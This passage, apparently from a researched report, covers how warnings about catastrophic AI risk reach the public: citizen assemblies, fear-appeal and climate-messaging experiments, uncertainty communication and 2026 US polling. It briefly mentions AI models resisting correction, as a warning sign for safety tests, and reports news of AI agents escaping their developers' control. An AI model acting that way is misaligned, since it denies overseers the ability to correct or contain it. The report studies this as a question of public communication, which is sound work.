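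Ireland has done best at reaching everyone, because it held referendums on questions from its assemblies. Voters followed the assemblies' advice on same-sex marriage in 2015 and on abortion in 2018. But an assembly can resemble the population and still reach a conclusion that the population rejects. In 2015 voters also refused to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates, which an assembly had recommended, and in 2024 they rejected two amendments on family and care that followed an assembly on gender equality.

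### Objections and replies

The organisers of an assembly can influence its answer by choosing the question. The committee that ran the French Convention divided members into groups on housing, work, transport, food and consumption. These topics all concern how people use energy, so the members barely discussed how France should produce it, including the role of nuclear power. The committee also had members vote on blocks of up to 13 measures at a time, and told them the rules only a few hours in advance. Members approved 43 of the 44 blocks, nearly all by at least 85 per cent. Giraudet and colleagues think that voting in blocks helped produce these majorities, since members could reject a measure only by rejecting its whole block.

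No organiser can avoid framing the discussion, but members can resist it. The French members removed the carbon tax from the agenda, rejected a 28-hour working week and backed a lower motorway speed limit that most experts had not suggested. Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the organisers influenced the members considerably but did not make the decisions for them. Organisers can also share control of the materials, as South Korea's did when they let both sides write their own chapters.

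People who accept an invitation may also differ from those who decline in ways that stratifying by age and education will miss. The French members cared more about the environment and trusted other people more than the general public did. Climate Assembly UK addressed the first difference by selecting members partly on how concerned they were about climate change. That corrects only for differences that organisers think to measure, and a sceptic willing to spend six weekends discussing the climate may not be a typical sceptic. Even so, a lottery with some self-selection usually represents the public better than the open meetings of the GM Nation? debate did.

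Governments also pick the proposals they like. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the French government favoured recommendations that offered people incentives over those that imposed rules. One good argument against making recommendations binding is that voters can remove a president but not 150 people drawn by lot. Even so, a president should not promise to pass recommendations on unfiltered, and a minister who drops one should give a reason.

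The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a harder problem. The more effectively deliberation changes participants' minds, the less they think like the public they are supposed to represent. Most people did not hear the arguments and have no obvious reason to defer to those who did.

Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll shows what the public would conclude under good conditions, and that people who did not take part still belong to the public that was sampled. This explains what the result means, but it will not persuade a driver who took no part to accept a new fuel tax. They also suggest publicising participants' reasons as well as their conclusions, and using automated moderators so that far more people can deliberate. The Carnegie Endowment (2020), which compared the French and British climate assemblies, also wanted them to start public debates that reach all parts of society.

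The French members could have asked for a referendum to put their technical measures to the public, but between 60 and 80 per cent of them voted against it. Some argued that the public would be less well informed than they were, or would use the vote to punish Macron, and many dreaded having to campaign. They had also made almost no use of about 3,400 contributions from the public, mainly because they were already overwhelmed with information. Having learned so much themselves, some members had come to see other people's ignorance as a reason to exclude them, which is close to the deficit model.

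### When governments used the results

The South Korean government had stopped work on the reactors before the citizens met, so it had to decide as soon as they finished. It had asked them a question with two possible answers, either of which it could carry out. French ministers had asked how to cut emissions across the whole economy, and they received a long list of recommendations from which they could choose. The recommendations that members had worked out in more detail did better.

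A route through parliament also helped. The terms of reference for Ireland's biodiversity assembly named the committee that would receive its report, so politicians from several parties had examined the recommendations before the government replied. Macron's promise led the French members to think they could bypass such scrutiny, but most of the large changes needed a law. When the climate bill reached the National Assembly, it attracted more than 7,000 proposed amendments.

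These are only a few cases, and governments may be more willing to consult citizens on decisions they could accept either way. Moon's reversal suggests a leader can follow a verdict that contradicts an election promise, although finishing two half-built reactors was easier than changing how a country heats its homes. DemocracyNext advises organisers to spend at least two months designing the assembly and getting a clear commitment from the authorities before they send invitations. It says this commitment is the main reason people agree to take part.

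## When does a warning lead to action, and when to denial, fatigue or mistrust?

Most people hear about a danger from a headline, a speech or a short video, and soon decide whether to act. Psychologists have studied such warnings for decades, mainly to find out how to get people to stop smoking, use condoms or go for medical checks. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to frighten people into following its advice.

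### Acting on the danger or on the fear

One of the most widely used theories of fear appeals is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. Suppose a woman hears on the radio that the river near her house may flood tonight. According to the model, she considers how bad a flood would be and whether it would reach her. If she thinks it won't reach her, she stops listening.

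Suppose a flood warning on the radio frightens a woman who lives by a river. It advises people to drive to higher ground. Her response depends on her sense of efficacy, which is her belief that the advice would work and that she can follow it. If she thinks driving to higher ground would keep her safe and she has a car, she goes. Witte calls this danger control. If she has no car, she can't escape the danger, so she turns to what Witte calls fear control and tries to reduce her fear instead. She may turn off the radio, decide that forecasters always exaggerate, or resent the person who is scaring her.

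Observers can easily mistake fear control for ignorance. A campaigner who sees people shrug may conclude that they have not understood the danger, and make the next message more frightening. If Witte is right, a more frightening message will not help people who understood the danger the first time and saw nothing they could do. This is a particular problem for catastrophic AI risk, because the threat is extremely severe and people have no obvious way to protect themselves.

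### What the fear-appeal experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled experiments from 127 papers, with 27,372 participants in 248 separate samples. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one, a neutral one or none. On average, the more frightening message shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the direction it recommended. Someone who received it would be closer to following the advice than someone from the comparison group about 58 times in 100.

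Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages work better when they also tell people that they can protect themselves. The data did not support the stronger claim that frightening messages backfire when they leave this out. The team also found no sign that very frightening messages do worse than moderately frightening ones, though only 21 samples included the three levels of fear needed to check. Messages worked better when they recommended doing something once, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommended a habit, such as exercise.

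*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute over whether fear appeals work. Opponents argue that fear makes people defensive and that such messages succeed only in rare cases. Both sides may be partly right, since fear appeals can work on average even if some people react badly. The results also depend on what a study measures. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, in this case against tetanus, and the fear appeal made no difference.

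Most of these experiments concern personal health, where people can act alone and benefit directly. A cyclist who fears a head injury can buy a helmet, but nobody can escape an AI catastrophe by changing their own habits. People can vote, write to a politician or join a campaign, but this will achieve little unless many others do the same. They therefore need some confidence that acting together can work, which researchers call collective efficacy. The health experiments provide little evidence on how to create it.

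### Dire messages about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison to AI risk, because no one person can stop it either. Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, argued that dire messages about climate change can produce denial. A forecast of catastrophe contradicts many people's belief that the world is basically just and orderly, and they can keep that belief by doubting the forecast.

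Feinberg and Willer first measured belief in a just world among 97 undergraduates at Berkeley, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. Among students who held the belief strongly, a dire message reduced scepticism about climate change if it presented the problem as solvable, but increased scepticism if it offered no solution. In a second experiment, which Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes, 45 people recruited online unscrambled sentences, such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", designed to strengthen or weaken their belief in a just world. They then answered questions about their climate scepticism, and the results again fitted the theory.

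These experiments had only 22 or 23 people in each of two groups. At that size, an effect must be at least about 0.85 standard deviations, roughly three times the average for fear appeals, to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected. Willer himself later joined in calling the studies underpowered, meaning too small to detect a realistic effect reliably. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) proposed repeating them with 6,860 people.

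Feinberg and Willer also contributed to *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). Its five replication studies, with 3,216 people, found limited evidence that three highly cited strategies are persuasive. The team then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six strategies shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. It is still plausible that people accept bad news more easily when it comes with a solution, which would fit the fear-appeal evidence on efficacy. But the 142 participants in Feinberg and Willer's earlier work are too few to establish that frightening forecasts cause denial.

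### Sharing the alarm and doing the work

The results of the largest test of climate messages depended heavily on what the researchers measured. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each participant received one intervention or, in the control group, read a literary passage. They then answered questions about their beliefs, their support for climate policies and whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could complete up to eight pages of a tedious task, searching for certain combinations of digits, and the researchers paid to have a tree planted for each page completed.

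| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Change from control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer to home | +2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation | +2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | "Doom and gloom" message about the consequences | +12.1% |
| Trees planted | None | No improvement |

The doom message was the best way to get people to share information, and it worked even on sceptics. But people who received it planted fewer trees than the control group. It also reduced support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate.

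Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that people who had just read about the scale of the problem may have felt that planting a few trees was futile, which is roughly what Witte's model predicts. But the interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so people may simply have run out of time or patience. After the researchers allowed for the time each intervention took, five interventions appeared to increase planting, although some of the negative effects remained. Half of all participants completed all eight pages, which also left little room for improvement.

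*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) later tested collective efficacy more directly. It compared 17 ways of encouraging climate advocacy among 31,324 US residents. The most consistently effective one described successful campaigns, told people that taking part would make them happier and more connected to others, and asked them to write about such experiences. It increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. The measures of advocacy went beyond survey answers and included writing a letter to a member of Congress, which the researchers delivered.

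That intervention combined efficacy with a promise of happiness, and Goldwert and colleagues did not test the two separately. Still, the result suggests that a warning about a shared danger could include an example of public pressure working and ask people to do something similar. Focusing on each person's own contribution to the problem looks less promising. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports that telling people their carbon footprint did not change what they did.

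The climate movement has had decades to build up successes it can point to. People who warn about AI have fewer, and if they invent or exaggerate one, they risk losing trust when listeners find out.

### When precautions cause concern

A warning often comes with news of what someone is doing about the danger. Officials may expect this to reassure people, but people may also take it as a sign that the danger is real.

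Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested how reading about precautions affects how threatened people feel by mobile phone masts. They gave 246 students and employees at the University of Innsbruck a short text about "electrosmog", the popular name for the electromagnetic fields around phones and masts. The text said that an international commission considered existing limits adequate to protect the public. Some participants also read about one of three precautions: keeping exposure as low as possible, keeping masts away from places such as schools and hospitals, or setting much stricter limits, as Switzerland had. People who read about a precaution felt more threatened than those who did not, though the difference for keeping exposure low fell just short of statistical significance.

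In a second experiment, with 84 people, some read that many local authorities wanted residents to help decide where masts should go. These participants trusted the authorities less to protect public health. This seems to contradict the experience of Sweden and Canada, where local control helped nuclear waste projects proceed. But the Innsbruck participants only read a sentence about having a say, while Swedish towns had the right to refuse. The sentence may also have sounded odd right after an assurance that the limits were adequate. Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016), in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, raise the possibility that precautionary messages seem inconsistent and so make people suspicious.

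The effects in both experiments were small. According to *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?*, most later studies found that precautionary messages make people think a risk is greater. In one study, however, brochures about electromagnetic fields did this even when they contained no precautionary information, only other material such as technical details. Part of the effect may therefore come from mentioning the subject at all, much as every message about GM beer and yoghurt put some shoppers off.

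Extra concern is a failure for someone trying to calm people about phone masts, but it may be what someone warning about a real danger wants. Keeping quiet about precautions also has risks. Because officials feared causing alarm about BSE, some of the people enforcing the rules didn't know why they mattered.

### Admitting uncertainty and drawbacks

Experts often worry that admitting how little they know will make people stop trusting them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and another on the BBC News website with 1,531. In one experiment, some participants read only that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure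 "could be somewhat higher or lower".

Across the four online experiments, giving a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and hardly affected trust in the source (0.03). Stating the uncertainty in words reduced trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21. On the BBC website, a range had no detectable effect on either. Results were similar for immigration figures, whatever people thought of immigration. Calling a number "estimated" did not reduce trust, mainly because readers did not notice that the word expressed uncertainty.

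The more important result is that people did not turn against the source, since it is sensible to trust a number slightly less after learning that it is uncertain. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. But individuals differ. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older studies in which between 25 and 49 per cent of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and between 8 and 20 per cent took it as the opposite.

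All these figures described the past or present, and statisticians had calculated most of the ranges from data. An estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is a forecast that depends heavily on judgement, and an honest range might run from under 1 per cent to over 50. Van der Bles and colleagues found that doubling the width of a range made little difference, but they did not test one nearly that wide. People might reasonably take such a range to mean that nobody knows. It would still be more informative than "there is some uncertainty", which could describe almost any forecast.

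Admitting the drawbacks of something you recommend has a more obvious downside. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reported that openness about a vaccine's negative features made people less willing to accept it but increased trust. The experiments had more than 13,000 participants, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. A health agency might get more people vaccinated this month by saying less, but it will need people to believe it when they are due another dose or when the next epidemic arrives.

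Openness about risks need not reduce trust, even at first. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a British trial from April 2021 in which researchers rewrote a persuasive vaccine message to set out the benefits, the risks and the quality of the evidence. Readers found the balanced version no less trustworthy, and those who were neutral or negative about the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. Speakers who want to reach doubters should therefore be wary of leaving out risks or weaknesses in the evidence.

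### After a quiet decade

Participants in the 63-country study received one intervention that lasted a few minutes. Outside experiments, people hear warnings repeatedly, and the disaster they are warned about usually doesn't happen. Weather forecasters worry that people will ignore warnings after false alarms, and the evidence on tornadoes is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that, other things equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), who surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states, found that residents' impressions of how often warnings were false were unrelated to their county's actual rate. They thought fears that false alarms make the public complacent might be overblown.

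With a tornado, everyone knows within hours whether the warning came true. Warnings about AI cover years or decades and usually give a probability, so it is much harder to say when one has failed. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that "the risk is 10 per cent this decade" and that "the risk is zero". The decade passes without a catastrophe. The chance of this was 90 per cent if the first claim was right and 100 per cent if the second was. The probability that the listener should now give to the first claim is

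0.9 / (0.9 + 1) = 0.9 / 1.9, or about 47 per cent.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a warning is right to put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent in every decade, and that otherwise there is no risk. After one decade without a catastrophe, the probability that the warning is right falls by only three points, to about 47 per cent. It would take 21 quiet decades in a row to bring it below 10 per cent. If the warning had put the risk at 90 per cent, a single quiet decade would cut its probability from 50 to about 9 per cent. If precautions had lowered the 10 per cent risk to 5 per cent, a quiet decade would be even weaker evidence about whether the original warning was right.

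Listeners may still decide that the warner was wrong. Many will have heard "10 per cent" as "this is going to happen", especially if the headline left the number out. They may also lump all the warners together and remember the one who named a year. If the warning led to expensive precautions, people can see what those cost, but they can't tell a disaster that was prevented from one that was never coming. The problem is worse for warnings of human extinction, because people can look back on such a warning only if it has not come true.

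Some of this loss of faith is reasonable, and people who issue many warnings should expect it. If someone issues ten separate warnings, each giving a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and no disaster follows, listeners should become more sceptical. A listener who started out thinking it equally likely that the warnings were right and that there was never any risk should now put the chance that they were right at about 26 per cent.

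A speaker can prepare listeners by giving the probability and the period together and by saying in the warning itself that the event will probably not happen. For example, the speaker could say, "We think there is a 10 per cent chance of this by 2036, so there is a 90 per cent chance that it won't have happened by then." Listeners will find this much easier to believe in 2026 than in 2036, when it would sound like an excuse, although it is an odd thing to say in a warning. This advice comes from arithmetic, not from trials with real audiences, and some listeners will hear only the 90 per cent and relax.

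The speaker can also name warning signs that people can check for before the decade is over, such as safety tests finding that new models resist correction more often than old ones. If these signs do not appear, the speaker should publicly lower the estimate.

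## What do people believe about catastrophic AI risk, and whom do they trust?

Many Americans already tell pollsters they fear that AI could end humanity, though how many depends on the question asked.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports on a national survey of US adults. The pollster Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) covers 3,008 registered voters surveyed between 29 May and 3 June. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* covers 2,177 adults who were asked about technology in general in February and March.

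| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Public First, in The Express Tribune | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate, including 17% "almost certain" |
| YouGov | Concern that a technology of any kind will cause the end of the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
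| The Argument | Likelihood that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

These results may be compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent can be concerned that AI could threaten human survival and still think extinction is unlikely. Campaigners will tend to quote the figure for concern, and sceptics the figure for likelihood.

When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, still reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

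Knowing more about AI does not reliably make people more or less worried about it. Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 adults how much they knew about AI for its March release, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of those who said "a great deal", 50 per cent were very concerned about AI, compared with 31 per cent of those who said "hardly anything". In an older YouGov survey, 63 per cent of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used them. But when Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about 20 possible harms, people who used AI every day both at work and at home were less worried than the general public about every one. Tully and colleagues had earlier tested people's knowledge instead of asking them to rate it, and found that those who knew more were slightly less afraid. These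 figures give little support to companies that hope to reduce fear by explaining AI, or to campaigners who hope to increase it that way.

### The parties begin to separate

Americans' views on AI risk may come to depend more on their politics. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026, 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives were concerned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious.

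Unlike opinions on climate change, fear of AI does not yet show which political side someone is on. In the Public First poll, 70 per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, as did 60 per cent of Donald Trump's voters, although Trump dismisses such fears. Most people in both parties also want the government to keep AI under human control, according to an Associated Press report on an October AP-NORC poll, published in Fortune as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

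### Slow down or stop?

In the AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

Support for stopping AI development altogether depends on the alternatives pollsters offer. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing development, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing it for its benefits, 48 per cent chose the pause and 31 per cent chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over full speed would probably accept something milder. In autumn 2025 the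 Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of 2,000 adults favoured an immediate pause until developers had proved the technology safe.

Independent checks are more popular than any of these. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent of people would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed.

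### Coxon's resignation and the weeks after it

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he cited unsafe development practices and a tendency to underestimate what AI can do. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

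Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave, as Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*. This made it harder to accuse him of speaking for money. He told her, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

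By 16 September, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had all called for slower development of advanced AI. Pollsters soon asked Americans what they thought of the idea.

### Did September change people's minds?

Polls can show that opinion has changed only if pollsters ask similar samples the same question more than once. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare, and most of the striking figures from September have no earlier equivalent.

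Comparing answers to different questions can produce a misleading trend. In March, 80 per cent of people told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI. In September, 73 per cent were concerned that it could threaten human survival. These figures don't show that concern fell by seven points, because the second question was about one particular danger.

Poll results may not be comparable even when the questions are similar. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent held that view in February, and AP-NORC found 64 per cent in October. These figures can't show whether opinion changed, because 16 per cent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, whereas AP-NORC's three answers account for nearly everyone. The published figures suggest that opinion barely moved, but leaving out Pew's unsure respondents raises its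 figure to 75 per cent (63 / 84) and suggests a fall of about ten points.

Two pollsters repeated a question before and after Coxon's resignation. Quinnipiac found in March that 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The figure was 53 per cent at the end of September, a difference well within the margin of error. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who said that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). That is the highest figure since Ipsos first asked in March, but chance alone could produce a difference of up to four points if each survey had about 1,000 respondents.

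Much of the growth in worry came before the summer of 2023. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, in which 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. Pew has asked the same question since 2022, and the figure rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent by the summer of 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Only people under 30 have kept growing more worried; among them, the share rose from 29 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2026. In Quinnipiac's series, though, the share of people expecting more harm than good rose from 44 to 55 per cent between April 2025 and March 2026. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes to AI worsened in 2026, after improving for two years.

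Some polling suggests a sharper change. YouGov described American concerns as "rising quickly" after its poll of 18 to 21 September, and also reported growing worry in Britain (*Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*). Even if worry did rise that month, Coxon may not have been the cause, because there were also many warnings in the news about AI agents that had escaped their developers' control.

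The repeated questions suggest that September changed general attitudes to AI very little, but they don't show whether more people now fear extinction. YouGov's question about the end of humanity comes closest to testing this, but it compares 2023 with 2026, so liberals could have become more worried at any time in between.

### Distrusting the companies and believing the warning

Anthropic's survey, the first in a series called the Public Record, gives the most detailed picture of whom Americans trust on AI. YouGov collected answers online from 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Anthropic asked which institutions they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used:

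| Institution | Share who trust it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust of AI companies, and Quinnipiac's September poll also found widespread distrust. Forty-five per cent of Americans said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, another 29 per cent said "not so much", and only 3 per cent said they had a lot.

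Independent experts are trusted most, but by fewer than half of people. The phrase "independent experts" also lets people imagine experts they would like. Real experts have employers, funding sources and records of past predictions, and the Cumbrian sheep farmers judged scientists on these things.

Government does better when surveys ask who *should* make decisions about AI. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people most wanted international scientific organisations to determine how advanced AI develops, followed by national regulators, independent scientific organisations and then AI companies. People can want government to regulate AI without trusting the government they have now. In Anthropic's survey, 71 per cent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, more than three times as many as trusted the federal government to make the decisions. AP-NORC found that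 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few people thought either party had the advantage on AI. The British public felt much the same about the regulation of GM food in 2003.

Many Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies but think their warnings are sincere. In the Public First poll, about half of Americans thought that leaders who say AI could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. If 74 per cent distrust the leaders, at least about a quarter of Americans (74 + 50 − 100 = 24 per cent) must hold both views. The two are compatible, since a person can believe that a leader is sincere about a danger and still want someone else to manage it.

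Staff at AI companies also expect much faster progress than the public does. In surveys from August 2026, which Anthropic published that October as *The AI expectations gap*, 91 per cent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so a leaflet about today's models would not bring their forecasts closer. An employee who warns of a catastrophe within a few years is relying on a forecast that most listeners do not share.

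British attitudes to AI companies look much the same. Three in five Britons are not fans of the biggest ones, according to *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026). *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (Euronews, 2026) describes surveys in Europe and the United States that found distrust of both technology executives and AI. None of these polls measured opinion in China or India, and American figures are a poor guide to countries with different politics and experience of AI.

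### What people do about it

Few voters treat AI as a priority. In the poll by The Argument, 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely, compared with one in eighteen of everyone else. The ratios depend on rounding, but expecting extinction evidently made little difference to what people wanted politicians to work on.

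The Argument's headline that these voters "don't care" is an overstatement, because someone who ranks AI third, behind the cost of living and health care, does care about it. The poll also dates from before September.

People have not stopped using AI either. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72 per cent of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in November 2024, and that 27 per cent use AI every day. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that about half of people in Britain use it every week, despite worries about privacy and trust. Continued use is only weak evidence that their fears are insincere, since one person giving up a chatbot would not make a catastrophe less likely.

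Protesting takes more effort than answering a poll, so it is better evidence of conviction. The Associated Press illustrated its October poll with a photograph of what it called a small group of people holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. One photograph can't show how large a movement is, but the small crowd seems surprising given a poll in which the share of respondents who fear for human survival corresponds to tens of millions of Americans.

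The elections of November 2026 gave everyone an easier way to act. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates from both parties campaigned on AI, but their topics were job losses, children's use of chatbots and the electricity bills that people blame on data centres. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly.

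Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures on them that CNBC counted in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. This was a backlash against the buildings and their effects on neighbours. Capital B reported that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

In March, 65 per cent of Americans said in a Quinnipiac poll that they would oppose an AI data centre in their community. Of those opposed, 72 per cent gave electricity costs as a reason, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise. They could choose only from those three reasons, so the poll could not show whether some also hoped to slow down a technology they considered dangerous.

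### Why so many worry and so few act

The simplest explanation is that many of the answers are shallow. "Somewhat concerned" is an easy reply to a pollster's question about a subject one has hardly thought about. In the older YouGov survey, 44 per cent of Americans said that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 62 per cent said the same of an act of God and 25 per cent of an alien invasion. If a quarter of people will give that answer about aliens, some of those who give it about AI are probably not reporting a settled belief either. Subtracting 25 from 44 would not give the percentage who have a settled belief about AI, because some people do believe in hostile aliens.

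Shallow answers would also explain why the results vary so much with question wording. They explain the growing gap between liberals and conservatives less well, since careless answers would not usually diverge by party. They also do not explain why someone who has thought about the danger still does nothing.

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, may be an example. Speaking to the Associated Press about AI, he brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill nearly everyone. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said, according to Fortune. This is low efficacy, which in Witte's model leads people to manage their fear instead of the danger. Americans have some reason to feel powerless. They distrust AI companies' leaders, they think neither party is better on AI, and their president opposes a slowdown.

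These polls measured distrust, though, not whether people believe collective action would work. Someone can distrust every politician and still expect a mass campaign to frighten them into acting. It is plausible that people have little faith in collective action, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect.

There is much more evidence that people worry about nearer harms. In Anthropic's survey, 64 per cent were worried about job losses, 56 per cent about people becoming unable to think for themselves and 52 per cent about misinformation. Respondents mentioned criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". In YouGov's survey on technology, 84 per cent were concerned about misinformation and 83 per cent about privacy, twice as many as feared the end of the human race. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that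 voters lean towards economic disruption when they have to choose whether that or loss of human control worries them more. Theusch, too, was mainly concerned about his job, and could picture driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night.

This explanation has limits too. When AP-NORC asked people to rate each goal separately, about equal numbers considered human control and protecting workers highly important. The order of priorities appears mainly when people have to choose. People also worry about more than what will happen to them. In March, a Quinnipiac poll found that 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 per cent of those in work were concerned about losing their own.

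The data-centre votes fit both of the last two explanations, because a ballot measure gives residents a way to act that plainly works and concerns their own water and electricity. To separate the two, we would need a vote that offered the same power without the local harm, such as a state referendum on whether companies may train more powerful models before passing an independent safety test. High turnout and a clear majority would suggest that people had lacked a way to act. If few voters took an interest, distance would be the better explanation.

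Two analysts who discussed the poll for The Argument, Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, thought the danger would seem theoretical to voters until it affected their own lives. Jain compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended it. Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI matter as much to voters as abortion. Voters would still have time to demand a response to a crisis of job losses, but they might not if the crisis came from the worst of the risks in these polls.

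## Which messages about severe AI risk have been tested, and what did they do?

Polls show that many people fear an AI catastrophe and that few act on the fear, but they can't show whether a different message would change the fear or the inaction. To learn that, researchers have to give people a message and measure how they respond. A handful of teams have done this, most of them since 2025. Several of these teams want the public to demand tighter rules on AI.

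### Do warnings raise concern?

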